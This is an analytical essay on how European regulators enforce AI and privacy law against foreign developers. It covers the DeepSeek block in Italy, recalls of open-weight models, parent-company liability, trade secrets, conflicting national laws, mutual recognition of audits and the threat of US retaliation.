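In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

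The order did not affect the model behind the chatbot. DeepSeek had released the weights of R1 ten days earlier under the MIT licence, and anyone in Italy could still download them from Hugging Face. Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud catalogue on 29 January. An Italian company that lost access to DeepSeek's app could therefore keep using the model.

The block still addressed the authority's concern, which was that Italians' conversations were going to servers in China. A model running on an Italian company's own machine sends nothing to DeepSeek. Blocking the service solves that kind of problem, but it does much less about a fault in the weights, such as unlawful training data or an ability to help with cyberattacks, because every copy has the same fault.

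Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, a common remedy for physical products. The provider of an open-weight model can delete its own download page, but it can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. The Commission could ask repositories and cloud companies to remove the model, and the larger ones would probably agree. That would make the model harder for ordinary businesses to find and more expensive to run, since a trillion-parameter model needs expensive hardware, but determined users would still have it. Interim measures are therefore most useful before the weights are released, when the Commission can still prevent copies from being made.

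DeepSeek did cooperate with another Italian regulator. In January 2026 the competition authority closed an inquiry into whether the chatbot warned users clearly enough about false answers, after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek may have responded differently because adding a warning takes little work, while the privacy authority was asking about the core of the service.

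### Holding the parent company responsible

Privacy regulators have dealt with long chains of companies for years. Pathak's *Traceability for privacy* draws on their cases, including one about online advertising. When somebody opens a web page, an automated auction sends details about the visitor to many companies, which bid to show an advertisement. IAB Europe, an industry association, designed the signal that tells these companies whether the visitor has consented. Belgium's privacy authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in 2022.

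Pathak argues that once the signal has gone out, it disappears into the bidders' private databases. If the visitor withdraws consent, nobody can practically check whether every bidder deletes the data. Similarly, an AI developer can attach a record to a dataset saying that an author has withdrawn permission, but it can't see whether every company that copied the dataset removed the text. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that IAB Europe shared responsibility for recording people's choices, but was not automatically responsible for what the bidders did with the data afterwards.

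France's regulator, the CNIL, took a more direct approach in September 2025, when it fined Google €325 million and the retailer Shein €150 million. Pathak describes the CNIL as treating each group as a single economic unit and holding the parent responsible, instead of working out which layer of software had caused each fault. This description fits Google better than Shein, because the CNIL fined Google's US company €200 million and its Irish subsidiary €125 million, but fined only Shein's Irish subsidiary.

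Whether this would work for AI depends on whether AI cases share two features of the French ones. First, the French violations were visible from outside. An inspector could open the website, decline tracking, and see which cookies the browser stored anyway. Second, the companies involved belonged to the same group, so whoever headed the group controlled all of them.

Anyone can see when a provider hasn't published a training-data summary or a chatbot doesn't say it is a machine. For violations like these, a regulator can fine the corporate group and leave it to work out internally who was at fault. But to detect unlawful training data or a skipped safety test, an investigator would still need records from inside the company.

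The second condition fails more often. SpaceX now owns Cursor's parent, so a regulator could try to hold SpaceX responsible for Cursor's conduct. But Moonshot, Fireworks AI and Cursor are separate businesses linked by contracts. No parent company controls the whole chain, and holding SpaceX responsible would not give the regulator Moonshot's training records. The maximum fine is also unclear, because Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and a court might have to decide whether that includes the turnover of the rest of the group.

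The GDPR's requirement that companies be able to demonstrate compliance may transfer better to AI law. It lets a regulator fine a company for having no evidence, without proving what happened to the data. The CNIL fined the data broker Tagadamedia partly because its records did not show which of two companies was in charge of the data. With a similar duty in AI law, regulators could hold a modifier responsible if it could not name its base model or produce the base developer's documents. Honest companies would then refuse suppliers who kept poor records.

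Rules risk demanding evidence that a company has no way to get. Pathak notes that European privacy guidance already makes deployers accountable for checking that a model's training data were lawful, although they can't audit the developer's training logs. A small employer that rents a hiring tool would be easy to fine but could do little to prevent the violation. A fair rule would punish the employer for failing to ask for the records or for ignoring warning signs, and punish the developer for not having the records.

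### Trade secrets

Developers often object that the requested evidence would reveal their methods to competitors. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar objection in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score, and the firm that calculated the score said its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that the firm had to give the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which would weigh the firm's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation. A company can therefore ask for limits on who sees its secrets, but it can't decide alone to withhold them.

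The Commission's procedure for AI cases is similar. A company has to justify its claim to secrecy for each document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not secret. When one company's secrets are evidence against another, only named outside lawyers and experts may read the full text, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. The accused company's staff see only the edited version.

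This should work reasonably well for documents. Weights are more dangerous to hand over because one stolen copy is worth as much as the original. Evaluators could examine them on the developer's machines, or run their tests inside protected hardware as in Attestable Audits, so the weights never leave the developer's control. The Commission also has to check outside experts' computer security before appointing them.

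Enforcing the rules across borders is harder because a promise to keep a company's information secret comes from only one government. Moonshot might trust a Chinese regulator with its training methods but not a European one, and the reverse might be true of OpenAI. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that adequately protects that information. Without such an agreement, two regulators investigating the same model would each have to collect the evidence separately.

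### When another country's law forbids an answer

Sometimes a company can't comply with one country's law without breaking another's. China, for example, restricts giving data to foreign authorities. These restrictions can keep a host's logs in the country, and they could also cover training records and internal emails.

In April 2024 the European Commission searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, during an inquiry into foreign subsidies. It demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries argued that handing them over would break Chinese law, but the EU courts refused to suspend the demand while the case continued. Regulators have to start by assuming they can demand records held abroad, since any company could otherwise put its records out of reach by choosing where to store them.

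Even when a regulator wins in court, a foreign company may still not hand over its records. The Chinese retailer Temu may be an example. The European Commission inspected its Irish premises in December 2025 under the EU's law on foreign subsidies, and has since taken the preliminary view that Temu failed to provide records about its organization and IT systems, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Temu has offices and many customers in the EU, and an AI developer with neither would be under much less pressure to comply.

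American companies, like Chinese ones, can face conflicting rules at home and abroad. In an August 2025 letter, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy to satisfy European or British rules could break American law. An American developer could cite that letter if it were asked to hand over its users' conversations.

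The simplest remedy is to put copies of the evidence in the regulator's country before any dispute begins. Authorised representatives must already keep the technical documentation in the EU. A law could extend this duty to test results, the names and hashes of base models, and the final hashes of logs, none of which contains personal data. If other evidence can't leave the country where it is held, the regulator could send inspectors there or accept a report from a local auditor whom both governments trust.

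A regulator can also act without the missing evidence. If a provider can't show that its model complies, the Commission can fine it for not answering. If the Commission finds non-compliance or a serious risk, it can also restrict the model's sale. This puts the burden of conflicting laws on the provider, which chose to sell in both places. That is harsh on a company that would like to answer but faces prosecution at home if it does.

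### Audits that stop at the border

Even if an auditor in Singapore has examined a model thoroughly, a German regulator may still want to repeat the work because it doesn't know whether the auditor is competent or which methods the auditor used. If five countries each insisted on their own audit, the developer would pay $1.5 million to $3 million in total, even at the lowest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

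Other industries reduce this duplication through accreditation, in which an official body checks that a testing or certification firm is competent and impartial. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, two staff members of Germany's accreditation body, explain that the system exists partly so that members of the World Trade Organization can recognize each other's results. Under such a system, the German regulator could rely on the auditor in Singapore without knowing it, as long as the regulator trusted the body that accredited the auditor and knew that both countries test against the same standard.

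Kuch and Kirmes consider the general procedures sufficient for AI but find that the technical methods are not ready. Standards bodies have not agreed on how to measure bias in a dataset or the robustness of a model, or on what result counts as a pass. Two accredited laboratories could therefore follow the rules, test the same model, and reach opposite conclusions. For complex models such as neural networks, certifiers mostly have to assess how the company manages its AI, which is weak evidence of what a particular model will do.

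The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that develops common approaches to evaluating advanced AI, according to Christoph. Christoph does not list China as a member, so results from the network's methods might not help with a model from China's Moonshot.

Recognition also needs a political agreement, which a government can withdraw. Swiss medical devices had free access to the EU market under such an agreement until May 2021, when the EU let the part covering them lapse during a wider dispute with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, although the devices had not changed. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, and those bodies could lose their recognition in the same way.

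The Commission follows stricter rules for its own evaluations. Before it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. An auditor whom Moonshot had just paid might therefore not qualify, however good its report. This rule protects independence but makes voluntary audits less useful for meeting legal demands.

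### Is access to a large market enough?

Supporters of rules that reach foreign companies argue that most of these obstacles shrink when a company wants to sell in Europe. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company that earns €200 million a year there will spend €10 million on compliance rather than give up those sales. Companies often follow the EU's rules everywhere because separate versions of a product are expensive, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." For an AI company, a separate version could mean training another base model for one region, which would be very expensive.

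When Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and the service returned within about a month. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

But companies can also leave the European market, or hold back some of their models, as Meta did with the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2. If enough companies did the same, Europeans would have fewer models to choose from and the Commission would have fewer companies to regulate. Threatening to cut off market access also gives the EU no leverage over a company such as Clearview, which has no European sales to lose.

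The US government objects to the rules themselves. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's technology law, and four other Europeans from entering the United States. Critics of the EU's approach add that American companies have to follow laws made by people Americans did not elect, and that small foreign developers can't afford lawyers in every market.

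Countries already apply their rules to foreign companies, which weakens the argument about elections. Foreign carmakers follow German safety rules when they sell cars in Germany, and the United States applies its export controls to chips made abroad with American technology. China's rules for generative AI cover foreign services offered to its public. The cost to small developers is a stronger objection, though the EU's exemptions for open-source models partly address it.

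Retaliation may limit enforcement more than any legal argument does. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra tariff of one percentage point would cost about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. Christoph puts the largest possible fine on Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. A threat of tariffs can therefore matter as much as the fine it is meant to prevent, and the tariffs would fall on European exporters who have nothing to do with AI.

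The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it will act, but slowly. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the relevant rules taking effect, and fined it €120 million two years later. An AI case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028 if it took as long, and the models concerned would probably be obsolete by then. Binding commitments, which a provider can offer during an investigation, would be quicker. Pandit warns that a provider can also respond by switching off the model under investigation and using another, so the commitments would need to cover how the provider tests all its models.

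European regulators have the least leverage over developers who release their weights for free. Moonshot earns nothing when a German company downloads Kimi K2.5, so it could ignore a fine without losing revenue from that company. Cursor, Microsoft and Fireworks AI sell access to models built on Kimi, and Cursor and Microsoft have European customers they could lose. A regulator that wanted to know how Moonshot trained its model would probably learn more by requiring those companies to ask Moonshot than by asking it directly.
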